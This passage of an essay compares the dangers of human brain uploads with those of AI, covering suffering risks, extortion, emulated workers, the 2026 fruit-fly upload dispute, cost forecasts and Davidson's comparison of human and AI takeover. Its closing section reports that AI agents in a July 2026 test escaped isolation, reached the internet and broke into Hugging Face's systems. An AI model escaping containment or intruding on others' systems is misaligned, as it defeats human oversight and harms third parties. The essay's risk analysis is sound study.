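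The rarity of torturers would not protect us if many people gained absolute power at once. Sotala and Gloor imagine that the makers of the first superintelligence tell it to give everyone alive a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. At an invented rate of one torturer per 100,000 people, eight billion people would include 80,000 torturers, each with their own planet or galaxy.

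Althaus and Baumann would screen the first uploads for malevolence, preferably with tests that a clever candidate cannot cheat. These might measure the brain directly, for instance by looking for signs of pleasure when a person sees others in pain. This should be easier with an upload, because testers can read its whole network. But the testers would need known cases to calibrate the test, and the malevolent people doctors have diagnosed are mostly those who got into trouble. Althaus and Baumann also warn that competition among uploads could bring malevolence back even if none of the first uploads were malevolent.

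### Threats

Someone who takes no pleasure in suffering might still inflict it to coerce others. Sotala and Gloor call it extortion when one party threatens to create and torture many minds unless another gives something up. The threat works only because the target cares about suffering.

Suppose the threatener gains *g* if the target gives in, pays a cost *c* to carry out the threat if the target refuses, and always does what he said he would. If the chance that the target gives in is *q*, the threat pays when

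*q* × *g* > (1 − *q*) × *c*.

Copying uploads would let a threatener create victims with few resources. If a threat used one hundredth of the resources he gained when a target gave in, he could gain overall as long as more than about 1% of targets gave in, and he would torture the victims each time a target refused.

An AI could make such threats without emotion. Uploads with malevolent traits might be more willing to make them than other people, and might carry them out from anger even when doing so no longer benefited them. Most uploads would also be good targets because they would care about copies of their children, their friends and themselves. An upload could protect itself by becoming a mind that never gives in, like the AI with an enormous aversion to blackmail that Haggstrom described. Then *q* is zero, and the threat is pointless if the threatener knows this. If he doesn't believe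 it, the victims still suffer.

### Suffering without malice

Most people do not seek suffering for its own sake. Sotala and Gloor cite an argument that people are "not evil, just lazy". Farmers, for example, keep animals in miserable conditions because it is the cheapest way to produce meat, and they would have little reason to continue if growing meat from cells became cheaper. Daniel's 2017 talk *S-risks* attributes only a tiny part of the danger to deliberate cruelty. If that is right, most of the danger comes from minds that do not care about suffering, and an AI could be worse than an upload.

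An AI that had killed every human might still cause mass suffering in the minds it runs on its computers. In Daniel's example, an AI that wants paperclips runs sentient simulations to learn more about paperclip production. It might also create worker programs that learn from pain, as people learn not to touch a hot plate. Sotala and Gloor add that an AI might simulate people in detail to study human psychology, then delete them. The argument that an indifferent AI has no reason to keep its victims alive applies to people who are in its way, but not to minds it finds useful.

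An AI with nearly correct values could be worse than one with alien values, because it would want living people in its world but might treat them terribly. Sotala and Gloor mention that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper dreams. A superintelligence that gave a value like this too much weight could keep enormous numbers of people in pain to protect their modesty. The same danger exists with uploads, since an upload of one of those Victorians would start with that value.

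Sotala and Gloor also discuss Yudkowsky's proposal for avoiding the worst outcomes, which is never to give an AI a complete description of what humans value. A small error could make an AI with such a description pursue the opposite, whereas an AI without one would not know which outcomes we consider worse than death. This would not work for an upload, which knows from its own life what hurts. A person who comes to hate somebody can use everything she knows about what makes people happy to make him miserable, even though a brain does not store its values as a single number that an error could turn negative.

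An upload might still be kinder on balance than an AI that is indifferent to pleasure and suffering, because most people have at least a slight preference for pleasure. Sotala and Gloor describe an argument by Shulman about civilisations that build computers to produce as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible per unit of energy. If both take the same energy to produce, even a slight preference for pleasure could leave far more happiness than suffering.

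Human sympathy has limits, though. Humans slaughtered about 68 billion animals for food in 2012, according to figures that Sotala and Gloor cite. They warn that a superintelligence that cares only about humans, or about minds sufficiently like ours, could ignore all other suffering. An upload who loved her family might run billions of simple worker programs without asking whether they could feel pain. She is less likely than an indifferent AI to neglect people, but she may neglect other minds just as badly, and she could also be cruel on purpose. Nobody has a good estimate of the net effect of these differences.

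### Faulty copies and isolation

Uploads could also be the victims, if they are conscious. The first ones would probably be the worst made. An error in modelling the chemicals that affect mood could leave a copy in constant panic or pain, perhaps unable to tell anybody. Daniel warns that the first artificial minds that can feel may be "voiceless", as an emulation with a badly damaged language system would be.

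Creating a few faulty test copies would be a serious wrong, but their suffering would be a small part of the world's total. More would suffer if a company put a million copies of the upload to work before anyone noticed the fault, because every copy would have it.

Daniel illustrates another danger with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. Matt's job is to persuade uploads to serve as virtual butlers in their owners' homes. When an upload called Greta refuses, he speeds her up so that she spends many months in solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. The story is fiction, not evidence that this will happen, and Daniel says that Greta's treatment is not itself an s-risk. But it shows how speeding up uploads could make cruelty easier. Matt makes Greta suffer only to get her to obey, and the few seconds he waits give him little time to feel sorry for her.

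To fit six months into five seconds, Matt would have to run Greta at about three million times human speed. If the computation rises in proportion to speed, the low end of Sandberg and Bostrom's range implies about 3 × 10²⁴ operations per second, far more than any computer can manage today.

Isolation could happen at much lower speeds, and by accident. At 100 times human speed, a one-hour network failure would last about four days for the upload, perhaps long enough to cause the mental deficits that people develop when cut off from sensation. If the connection failed on a Friday evening and nobody repaired it until Monday morning, the upload would be alone for about eight months. A program that paused her whenever she lost contact would prevent this at almost no cost, but only if someone thought of it and her owner wanted to use it.

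### Copied workers

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) gives the most detailed account of working uploads, which Hanson calls ems. He expects copying to push wages down to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of an em's hardware. Ems would work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day. Short-lived copies called spurs would do most of the work. An em would make a spur at the start of a task, and the spur would end or retire when it finished, often after an hour or so.

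Hanson does not think these lives would be miserable. He points out that a poor em need not feel hunger, exhaustion or pain, and could spend its leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings. He expects ems to see a spur's end as something like forgetting an afternoon's work. A reviewer in Reason (*Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*) doubts that spurs would accept this, since each is a fully aware copy with its own identity. The reviewer adds that a rebellious spur would have little chance to save itself, because it gets only enough energy and computing time for its task.

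Hanson thinks forced labour would be possible but usually not worth an owner's trouble, because free workers would already cost little more than their hardware. This is persuasive only if wages are at the bottom of his range. If hardware costs $10 an hour and wages are $12, an owner who stops paying wages must still pay for the hardware, and so saves at most $2 an hour. But if wages are four times the hardware cost, or $40, the owner saves $30 an hour, which is a strong incentive.

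In an exchange on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that owners would motivate ems with terror. Hanson replied that Soviet and Nazi slave labourers were not known for high productivity, and that threats of pain help only with routine physical work. He said nobody thinks torture would make the few hundred most productive people alive produce more. Caplan answered that most research on motivation concerns workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, worked in fear of death and built the bomb quickly. Caplan thinks terror often fails because masters cannot tell who is slacking, so they punish people who are doing their best. He argued that owners of many copies of one person would know exactly what that person could do.

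Caplan's example is a single project, and its scientists may have had motives besides fear. Another of his criticisms of the book also weakens his case. In an earlier Econlib post (2016), he asked why employers would not simply copy humble workaholics who are content to serve, and employers who could do so would have little need for terror.

Employers would select uploaded workers for output, not contentment. *Superintelligence 18*, an online guide to part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists some reasons for hope, such as that the workers selected would probably enjoy work and would not get injured. But Bostrom warns, in a passage that Sotala and Gloor quote, that anxious or unhappy minds might be more productive. In that case, competition could fill the economy with miserable workers even if no employer wished them harm.

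Cost might prevent some other abuses, such as the games Sotala and Gloor worry about, in which players kill thousands of sentient characters for fun. Hanson expects intelligent characters to be too expensive for most virtual worlds, which makes sense if each one needs as much hardware as a player. Cheaper computers or simpler minds that can still suffer would remove that protection.

### Captivity without death

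Hanson expects most ems to fear mind theft, in which somebody steals a copy of an em and tortures or enslaves it. He thinks ems would have many ways to prevent it. But the backups that protect an em from accidental death also give thieves more copies to steal. Hanson estimates that an em could afford to save a copy of itself at least every five subjective minutes. A thief would need only one copy, and an em that kept them all would have about 105,000 after a subjective year.

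Fainting, madness or death can end a human victim's torture, but a captor could restore an upload to an earlier state each time and start again. Hanson thinks uploads would usually have a right to suicide, but someone who stole a copy would not respect it. Even if the victim deleted herself, the thief could run another copy that did not remember escaping. She might also stay captive after he lost interest, because the program would keep running until somebody turned it off or the hardware failed.

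An expiry date might limit how long suffering lasts. Daniel remarks that making a superintelligent AI shut down by default after 1,000 years would do little to prevent extinction but would stop suffering from lasting longer than that. Similarly, hardware makers could build machines that stop running an upload unless an outside inspector regularly renews permission. This would work best against neglect and against owners who want to stay within the law, since a capable thief could build or modify his own hardware.

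### Detecting suffering in an emulation

Inspectors would also need to know whether an upload was suffering, but she might be unable or forbidden to tell them. Access Monitor Prevent proposes a way to solve this problem for digital minds in general.

The first step, access, is to permit only those advanced digital minds whose experiences we can know about. A mind passes if a series of small changes could in principle turn an ordinary human brain into it. Each change must preserve how the parts work together and replace no more than a tenth of the system.

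The reasoning behind this test uses a thought experiment in which scientists gradually replace a woman's neurons with chips that do the same job while she looks at a red apple. If she saw green by the end, her experience must have changed at some point, and the scientists could switch back and forth across that point to make the apple flicker between red and green for her. But because the chips do the same job as the neurons, she would go on believing and saying that nothing had changed. The proposal's supporters find it implausible that a rational person could miss such a change. They conclude that the digital version, if it is conscious at all, has experiences, including pain, much like the original's.

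One objection is that the change might be gradual. If it were spread evenly over ten replacements, each difference might be too small to notice. The argument also does not prove that the digital version is conscious, but this matters less here, because a mind that feels nothing cannot suffer.

The other two steps are simpler. Inspectors monitor the permitted mind for patterns of activity that accompany suffering in humans, and they prevent it from entering those states by controlling what happens to it or changing how it responds.

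Uploads suit this proposal much better than AI, because an accurate emulation preserves the organisation of a human brain, which a trained AI almost certainly lacks. The proposal's supporters see this as a moral reason to prefer emulation. Someone worried mainly about harm to digital minds could therefore favour uploads even if they are more dangerous to everyone else.

The proposal would protect faster or copied uploads better than redesigned ones. Even removing the part that produces pain would make an upload fail the test. Supporters suggest allowing small modifications and testing the result after each one, but they accept that repeated changes would make us less certain of what the mind experiences.

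Faulty early copies could also suffer. Testing has to take place before anyone runs the emulation, since running it could already cause suffering, but a team may not discover a fault until the emulation is running. Testing and monitoring also don't restrain an owner who wants his uploads to suffer, and he could use the monitoring to check that his methods were working.

Preventing an upload from suffering at all might make her more dangerous to others. Like the patients with frontal brain damage, she might sacrifice people more readily if their pain no longer upset her. Blocking only extreme or prolonged suffering would be safer, but someone would have to decide how much guilt an upload should feel.

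### Weighing extinction against something worse

If uploads make both very good and very bad futures possible, somebody has to decide how much risk of the worst is acceptable. A simple way to set out the choice is to give extinction a value of 0, the best future a value of 1 and the worst a value of −*k*. A path with a chance *p* of the best, a chance *q* of the worst and extinction otherwise then has an expected value of

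*p* − *k* × *q*.

Developing uploads is better than certain extinction only if *p* is greater than *k* times *q*, where *p* is the probability of the best future, *q* is the probability of the worst, and *k* is how many times as bad the worst future is as the best is good. Suppose that *p* is 30% and *q* is 2%. If *k* is 10, the expected value is 0.30 − 0.20 = +0.10, so the gamble is better than extinction. If *k* is 100, the expected value is 0.30 − 2.00 = −1.70, and extinction is much better. The two options are equal at *k* = 15.

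Comparing two gambles is more useful, because certain extinction is not the only alternative. Suppose an AI path has a 20% chance of the best future and a 0.5% chance of the worst, because the AI is more likely to kill us and less likely to torment anyone.

| Value of *k* | Certain extinction | Upload path | AI path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.28 | +0.20 |
| 10 | 0 | +0.10 | +0.15 |
| 100 | 0 | −1.70 | −0.30 |

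Uploads are the better choice when *k* is below about 7, and AI is better when *k* is higher. These probabilities are illustrative. If indifferent AIs are actually more likely than uploads to create vast numbers of suffering minds, and the upload path also has the higher chance of the best future, then uploads are better at every value of *k*.

Once the two futures have been described, choosing *k* is an ethical judgment that no experiment could settle. Sotala and Gloor explain that classical utilitarians treat happiness and suffering symmetrically, so if the worst future contains as much suffering as the best contains happiness, *k* is 1. People who give priority to whoever is worst off would choose a higher number. So would those who care more about helping existing people than about creating happy new ones, because they see less value in a future full of new happy lives. For people who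 believe that no amount of happiness can make up for torture, no finite *k* is high enough, and they would reject the upload path in this example however good its best outcome was.

Sotala and Gloor recommend looking first for measures that reduce one risk without increasing the other, since people who disagree about *k* could all support them. Good candidates include screening the first uploads for sadism and pausing any upload that loses contact with the outside world.

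## Emulation experiments and forecasts of when uploads could exist

Screening the first uploads for sadism matters only if someone can make an upload. Researchers have come closest with a model of a fruit fly's brain. In March 2026 a start-up announced that it had uploaded a fly, and many neuroscientists objected. Their objections also apply to human uploads, because they concern what a copy can lack while still seeming accurate.

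### How a connectome becomes a running model

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published the first one for a whole adult fly brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. After software had traced the neurons through the microscope images, people spent the equivalent of 33 years correcting its mistakes, as Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*

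A connectome is only a wiring diagram, so modellers have to add rules for how signals travel through it. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, chose very simple ones. Each model neuron has a voltage that drifts back to −52 millivolts when nothing disturbs it. Signals from excitatory neurons push the voltage up, and signals from inhibitory neurons push it down. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to −52 and sends a signal to every neuron it connects to. The strength of that signal is

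number of synapses × 0.275 millivolts,

with a minus sign if the sender is inhibitory. Each signal fades faster than the voltage can respond, so on these equations about 160 excitatory synapses have to deliver one at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

Every neuron in the model has the same settings, although real neurons differ in shape, chemistry and sensitivity. Only the first row of this table comes from measuring the fly whose brain the consortium mapped.

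| Part of the model | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and through how many synapses | Microscope images, after tracing and correction |
| Whether a neuron excites or inhibits others | A machine-learning prediction from the images |
| Voltages, delays and rates of decay | Earlier fly studies and models |
| Effect of a single synapse | One number for the whole brain, tuned by trial and error |
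| Activity without any stimulus | Assumed to be zero |
| Neuron shapes, direct electrical contacts, long-range chemical signals, hunger and other internal states | Left out |

The model has about 127,400 neurons, fewer than the finished map, probably because Shiu and colleagues used an earlier release. According to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, that release had 127,978 neurons, and most of the missing cells were light-sensing.

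### Predictions checked in living flies

The main test was feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats through. Shiu and colleagues switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and checked whether activity reached the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. Activity reached that neuron in every run, but in only 1 run out of 100 when they shuffled the connection strengths at random, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

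They also made predictions that nobody had tested. One group of taste neurons was thought to attract flies to low concentrations of salt, but in the model these neurons suppressed feeding unless the sugar signal was strong. The researchers then bred flies in which light could switch on the same neurons, and the flies behaved as predicted, even though the model relied only on a wiring diagram and one tuned number.

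The largest test covered 106 types of neuron in the feeding region. The model predicted that 11 of them would make the fly lift its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. However, 92 types had no effect in living flies, so predicting "no effect" for every type would have been 87% accurate, and the model missed 4 of the 14 types that did have an effect.

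Shiu and colleagues report 91% agreement with experiment across all 164 predictions they could check, or 84% without the large test. The model failed on some inhibitory neurons because its neurons are silent until stimulated, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. It also failed on a cell type that seems to work by releasing neuropeptides, chemical signals that the model does not include.

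An uploaded person's temperament could depend on the chemicals that the fly model leaves out. The model predicts simple reflexes well without them, so success with reflexes is weak evidence that an emulation has copied a person's temperament.

### Eon's fly

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg, the chief executive of Eon Systems in San Francisco, posted that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. In the company's video, a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and eats, while dots representing the brain light up beside it. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the company joined the model by Shiu and colleagues to an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. Shiu now works for Eon.

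The program repeats a loop every 15 milliseconds. Events in the virtual world, such as touching sugar, activate sensory neurons in the brain model, and the activity spreads through the network. The program then reads a few descending neurons, which in a living fly carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns their activity into instructions such as "go forward" or "turn left". The body moves, which changes what the fly senses.

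A separate controller, not the brain model, moves the legs. Engineers had already trained it to walk by imitating real flies. In a living fly, much of this control comes from about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. Eon's fly has none of them. It also uses only a handful of the more than 1,000 descending neurons, and Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. They admit that the visual activity in the video is "decorative", since it barely affects what the fly does, and that learning, hormones and internal states are largely missing.

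Eon compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine, which is reasonable if the aim is to predict where the car goes. But *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an article responding to the claim, points out that the brain model could be replaced by a short script that makes the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. The video would look much the same, so it cannot show that the connectome is doing anything useful.

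Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington made a similar point with an experiment, described in the preprint *The digital sphinx*. They connected a model of a nematode worm's nervous system, which has 302 neurons, to a virtual fly body through an artificial network. They trained this network by trial and reward to turn the worm's neural activity into a fly's leg movements. The virtual fly walked, even though worms have no legs. In published reviews, referees supported the criticism of Eon but asked for better evidence. Worms crawl by rhythmic bending, so the worm's network may have supplied a useful rhythm. The referees wanted the team to repeat the experiment with a random network and with shuffled worm connections.

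Eon's fly needs the same controls. Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connections in the original brain model and showed that the wiring mattered for feeding, but nobody has published such a test of the fly in the video. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says it is unclear whether Eon's model is any more accurate than a random network. The method is not entirely clear either. According to the article, Eon trained its networks by trial and reward, whereas Eon describes mappings set by hand and controllers trained by imitation.

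### Where the accuracy figures come from

Reports gave the accuracy of Eon's fly as either 95% or 91%. According to Eon's announcement, as reposted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, the 2024 model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy, a figure Futurism repeated. Andregg claimed 91% "behavioural accuracy" for the upload itself, according to Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026).

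The second figure matches the 91% of 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues reported. *Муха на экране*, an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант, notes that the first figure does not appear in their paper. It may come from the 101 correct answers out of 106. Both figures describe a brain model without a body, tested on feeding and grooming. They do not measure how closely Eon's virtual fly resembles a living one, and nobody has published a figure that does.

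Some of the people closest to Eon describe its result more cautiously than its announcement did. Shiu told The Transmitter that the result is not a full copy of a fly, and that he might prefer to call it an embodied model. Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to the company, says in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that he had advised against claiming an upload without very good evidence.

Andregg replies that uploading comes in degrees. But if using some real wiring makes a model a partial upload, then the 2024 model and many others already qualify. A stricter test would start by training a living fly, for example to avoid a particular smell. If researchers then scanned its brain and the copy avoided the smell, while copies of untrained flies did not, the copy would have retained something specific to that fly. Current models would probably fail, because they count synapses without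 measuring the strength of each one, and memories may depend on that strength. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* calls for the field to agree on definitions and success criteria. This would be especially useful before anyone tries to upload a person, since the first company to try will have a financial stake in whether the result counts as an upload.

### A complete male fly, and its video games

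Researchers have since filled one of the gaps in Eon's model. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 3 September 2026) maps a male fly's brain and nerve cord together. An earlier version, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), reports 166,691 neurons. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

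Adding the nerve cord lets modellers follow signals from the brain much closer to the muscles. Another recent map of a fly's brain and cord, described in Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped*, suggests that local circuits control much of walking and flying. If so, Eon's fly lacked much of the circuitry that controls a real fly's movement, and the trained controllers hid this omission.

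Within days, programmers had connected the male fly's connectome to video games, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. In one demonstration, each frame of the shooter Doom stimulates the model's sensory neurons, and the resulting activity controls the game. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) quotes the programmer as explaining that the program stimulates two dopamine cells as reinforcement when the character takes damage. To a viewer, it looks as if a virtual fly is getting hurt. Other people made the model trade cryptocurrency or play Minecraft, and one Reddit user worried that they were torturing it.

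Mineault replies that nobody has uploaded a fly, that the virtual brains are not conscious, and that no fly is in torment. He looked for the code behind the demonstrations and found that most do not run a full loop from sensation through the connectome to movement. The virtual fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber has learned a single track, makes little use of what it sees and fails on other tracks. In some projects, programmers trained a flexible network on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome itself until it played well. In both cases the fly's wiring hardly matters. He also lists what the connectome omits, including the strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron.

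This is convincing evidence that no fly has been uploaded. It is slightly weaker evidence that no simulated fly suffered, because a system could in principle feel something without being an accurate copy. Still, we have no particular reason to think these programs feel pain. Stimulating two simulated dopamine cells changes some numbers, and labeling that change punishment does not make it painful. Andregg told reporters that Eon's fly is conscious in a limited way, but he offered little evidence beyond its ability to respond to stimuli such as smell and taste.

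The demonstrations are less worrying than how quickly they appeared. The Doom programmer posted his three days after the connectome was published. He and the others presumably thought of the fly as a toy, so their behaviour is little evidence of cruelty. But anyone can download the connectome, and if somebody published a human emulation in the same way, strangers would begin to experiment on it before anyone had time to work out whether it could suffer.

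### What these models can test about safety

Studying value drift in emulated flies before anyone uploads a person would be useful, but Eon's fly is unsuitable because its experiences do not change its neural connections. After a simulated century, it would respond to sugar just as it did on the first day. A company could truthfully announce that such an emulation had shown no drift for 100 subjective years, but the result would be meaningless.

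Researchers can test an emulation for drift only if it includes plasticity, the process by which experience changes the connections between neurons. They could then keep living and emulated flies in similar conditions and compare how their preferences change. Mice would be better subjects because they care for their young and live in groups, but even an accurate mouse emulation would not show how stable a person's moral beliefs would be.

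A human upload without plasticity could not form lasting memories, so she would be of little use for work that takes longer than a conversation. Even if someone left plasticity out to keep her values fixed, her owners would have a strong reason to add some form of learning. If they did not know the brain's own learning rules and invented a substitute, her values might drift in ways that no human's values ever have.

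A partial emulation could also be unsafe from the start. A reader of *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks whether an imperfect human upload would lose her abilities or her good values first. Losing her abilities first would be obvious and mostly harmless to others. But an upload who lost her values first might still be able to do her job, so her makers could put her to work without noticing the loss. Some patients with frontal brain damage reasoned normally but were more willing to sacrifice people, which suggests that values could go first.

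Two other readers disagree about how much error a brain tolerates. One argues that artificial networks keep working after engineers delete connections or add noise, and that brains should be at least as robust because they evolved in noisier conditions. The other replies that robustness to random errors does not protect against an error that is the same everywhere. For example, a typical dose of LSD is about 100 micrograms, of which perhaps one reaches the brain, yet it changes a person's experience enormously. The first reader answers that LSD also visibly affects small groups of neurons in a dish, so modellers could catch such an error by comparing their simulation with neurons in a dish.

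Both readers have a point, but the second reader's worry applies more directly to character. The fly model's neurons all share the same simplifications, so its errors are not independent. Comparing small groups of neurons would catch errors that show up in a dish, but would miss those that appear only when the whole brain deals with other people.

An upload could score high on accuracy and still lack a conscience. Suppose that only 1% of a person's decisions involve a serious temptation to harm someone. An upload with no conscience, but otherwise a perfect copy, could make the same decision as the original 99% of the time. The large test on flies had a milder version of this problem, since the model scored 95% despite missing 4 of the 14 cell types that mattered. A useful test of an upload would focus on the rare decisions where conscience makes the difference.

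Human uploads could also rely on a component like Eon's walking controller. If an emulation had poor control of speech, its makers might use a language model to turn its neural activity into fluent sentences. The language model could then supply much of the warmth and good sense that visitors noticed. Testers could check whether the emulation contributed to these qualities by replacing the emulation with a shuffled network and seeing whether visitors could tell.

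### The cost of a mouse

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as a fly. Asimov Press reports that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, expected a mouse connectome to take up to 17 years. Twenty electron microscopes would take about five years to produce 500 petabytes of images, at a cost of $200–300 million. Correcting the neuron tracing by hand would cost another $7–21 billion.

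The newer estimate is about $100 million and five years. It relies on three advances. A swelling gel enlarges brain tissue to twenty times its size, so researchers can image it with ordinary light. Protein labels colour neurons differently, making them easier to tell apart. An AI tool from Google does much of the correction that people used to do. If the estimate is right, the price has fallen by a factor of between 70 and 210 in about three years. But the estimate is for a project that nobody has finished, and such projects often cost more than planned.

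At the same price per neuron, a connectome of a human brain, which has 86 billion neurons, would cost about $120 billion. On Wellcome's figures, it would have cost $9 trillion to $26 trillion. The real cost could be lower if the methods keep improving, or higher because human neurons tend to be larger. Either amount would pay for only the wiring diagram, and Asimov Press argues that an emulation also needs accurate neural activity, hormones, some cells that are not neurons, and plasticity.

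Computing power is already closer to the scale of a human brain than scanning is. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of real speed. If speed rose in proportion to the number of processors, running the simulation in real time would take about 1.7 million of them. The simulation was not a copy of anyone's brain, because the team guessed most of the wiring from one researcher's MRI scan, which cannot show individual cells, and gave each neuron between a fifth and a tenth of the synapses it should have.

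### When uploads might arrive

Forecasts of uploading are older than any of these experiments. Some years after the 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg built a model that combined uncertain estimates of progress in fields such as computing and brain scanning. Emulation requires every part of the process to work, so its date depends on the slowest part. For example, if scanning, modelling and computing each have an independent 50% chance of being ready by 2050, the chance that all three are ready is only 12.5%. The results of such models depend on their inputs, which can quickly become outdated, as the change in the price of a mouse brain shows.

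Current forecasts differ a good deal. Asimov Press expects the first emulations of flies or young fish within years and the first human emulation probably within a few decades. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, much of the fly research community thought before Eon's announcement that uploading even a fly was probably decades away. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an emulation, since a model may be called one long before it can do everything the original fly could do. The risks from enhanced uploads depend on meeting that stricter standard. If a faithful fly emulation is decades away, expecting a faithful emulation of a human, who has 600,000 times as many neurons, within the same period looks optimistic unless AI speeds up the research considerably.

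The best survey on the subject asked a slightly different question. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, questioned 67 researchers and forecasters in early 2025 about computer systems capable of subjective experience, whether they were brain simulations or AI. The median estimates of the chance that such a mind would exist were:

| By the end of | Median probability |
|---|---|
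| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

These forecasts cover digital minds of any kind, not just uploads. The participants thought brain simulations were the type most likely to be capable of experience at all, but they expected machine learning to produce the first digital mind. Their probabilities for uploads alone should therefore be lower, perhaps much lower. Caviola and Saad also warn that they probably recruited too many people who already considered digital minds likely or important.

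Most participants (89%) thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Caviola and Saad suggest that this may partly reflect confidence that such AI is coming soon, more than a belief that it has to come first. If the participants are right, AI at least as capable as the first human upload will probably already exist when that upload is created.

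## What the behaviour of current AI systems adds to the comparison

If AI comes first, people can watch how it behaves before they have an upload to compare it with. Dearnaley's ranking of the two dangers depends on how likely engineers are to align an AI, and the systems of 2025 and 2026 give some evidence about that, though it is mixed. Current models are often kinder than people, but some have broken into another company's computers.

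### Why a human ruler might be worse

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares a person who uses AI to take over the world with an AI that takes over by itself. Davidson leans towards thinking the AI takeover would be less bad, though he calls the piece a rough research note.

Davidson first compares how each kind of mind learns to behave. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from selfishness when nobody notices. An AI company, however, chooses what to reward, so it can train a model extensively to be honest and kind. It can also monitor the model's actions and even its reasoning far more closely than a parent can monitor a child. Davidson thinks this already works because he finds current models much nicer, more patient, more honest and less selfish than people.

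This comparison is based on impressions rather than measurements, and it is slightly unfair to people. A chatbot doesn't need money or compete for promotion, so it lacks some common motives for lying, and most people are also honest when they have nothing to gain by lying.

Davidson thinks a bigger problem with his argument is that it should compare only the people and AIs that would seize power, since most people never would and perhaps most AIs wouldn't either. This could reverse the ranking, because we know much less about what AIs might want. Suppose we score minds on their values, with higher scores being better. People average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AIs average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. If only minds that score below −2 seize power, the people who do so average about −2.4 and the AIs about −3.6. The AIs that seize power would then have worse values than the people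 who do, even though AIs have better values on average.

Davidson gives two reasons to doubt that the reversal would be this large. First, whether a mind seizes power may depend less on its long-term goals than on whether it respects rules and accepts correction. If those traits were unrelated to its goals, AIs that took over would still average 1 in the example. He thinks they are partly related, since a company that failed to make its AI accept correction has probably also done worse at giving it good values. Second, he expects AIs to care about things that humans recognise, because he thinks humans and AIs naturally sort the world into the same concepts.

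The people who seized power would not be typical either. Davidson expects them to be self-obsessed and manipulative, and more likely than an AI to act from sadism or revenge. Some might behave better once they had everything they wanted, but Dearnaley's example of dictators who own palaces and still don't retire suggests otherwise.

Davidson's main reservation about AI concerns future training. Companies are running out of internet text, so they may train models mostly on automated tasks, such as writing software, in which a program gives the reward. This would favour traits like persistence, efficiency and ignoring whatever the task does not strictly require. An AI with mainly those traits might use the future for something that people find worthless. He suggests training software agents in simulated companies, with colleagues and customers, and sometimes judging them on honesty and helpfulness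 as well as results.

### From a human ruler to an upload

Davidson's worry about human motives applies directly to uploads. A company founder who secretly uploads himself before anyone else can closely resembles the person Davidson fears.

A volunteer chosen by a panel is different because she did not seize power. If the panel could measure the scores in the example above and accepted only people above 1, its candidates would average about 1.5, which is better than the average AI. Real tests of character are far less accurate, but the calculation shows that much of Davidson's case against humans depends on how the human comes to power.

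Davidson's point about competence does not apply to enhanced uploads. He thinks it very important that a human ruler could make disastrous mistakes, for example in handling threats, that a much more intelligent AI would avoid. But an enhanced upload would be as intelligent as the AI. Davidson also concedes that an ordinary person who followed an AI's advice could do equally well.

An upload could be worse than a human ruler in two respects. First, a human ruler needs an AI that obeys him, so developers could guard against a coup by training AIs to refuse to help with one. This safeguard would not stop an upload with enough copies of herself, because she would not need anyone else's co-operation. Second, an upload's values might drift until they were as hard to predict as an AI's, while a human ruler keeps an ordinary brain.

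The advantage Davidson sees in training AI systems has no real equivalent for an upload, because the person's upbringing is over by the time of the scan. The people running the upload could still reward good behaviour, but the upload would know why they were doing it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI unintentionally tested Davidson's claims about reward and monitoring. The company was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws, and it had relaxed some of its usual safeguards. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves using software tools. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that should have been isolated found ways to communicate and to reach the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

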